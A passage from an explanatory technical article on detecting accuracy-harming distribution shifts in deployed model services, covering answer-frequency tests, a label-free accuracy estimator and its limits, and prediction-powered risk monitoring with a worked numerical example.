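An alarm based on confidence or distance can also miss a change. When Saeed and colleagues changed how often each option was correct, such alarms detected the change in at most 1% of streams. A test that compared how often the model chose each answer with the usual frequencies detected it in 95% of streams for the smaller model and 99% for the larger, after about 36 questions. It raised false alarms in 6% and 10% of unchanged streams, respectively. A multiple-choice service can run this test on its final votes, but open-ended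 answers may have no stable frequencies to compare.

### Why some labels are still necessary

No label-free method can measure accuracy under every shift, so every practical method assumes something about the shift. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) proved that, in general, finding a model's accuracy on new unlabelled data is as hard as finding the best predictor for that data.

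Their own method sets a confidence threshold so that the share of familiar examples above it equals the model's accuracy on them. If the model is 70% accurate, 70% of its scores lie above the threshold. The share of new scores above the same threshold is the predicted accuracy on the new data. The method did well on image benchmarks, but it relies on confidence and accuracy falling together. In Gani and colleagues' results, DeepSeek-8B was less confident on legal questions than on competition maths but more accurate, so the method would probably have predicted a sharp fall in accuracy.

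A small labelled sample can correct such an estimate. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use another model's answers as substitute labels for N unlabelled questions, and measure the resulting error on n labelled ones. In its simplest form, the estimated risk is

$$\hat R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\tilde\ell_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(\ell_i-\tilde\ell_i\bigr)$$

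where ℓ is the loss according to the true label and $\tilde\ell$ the loss according to the substitute. For pruning, both would come from requests on which the service had also run the full vote. If the substitute labels show losses on 3% of 2,000 unlabelled requests, but show two losses in 100 labelled requests where the true labels show four, the estimate is 3% + 2% = 5%.

The monitor raises an alarm when there is strong statistical evidence that the average risk since deployment exceeds the original risk by more than a set tolerance. The probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen level, however poor the substitute labels are. However, the monitor is not guaranteed to detect a harmful shift quickly.

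An average since deployment also responds slowly to change. If the risk is 2% for nine months and then jumps to 10%, the average doesn't pass 5% until the sixth month after the jump, even with perfect measurement. Monthly averages would show the change sooner, but each would be based on fewer labels, and the false-alarm allowance would have to be split among the months.
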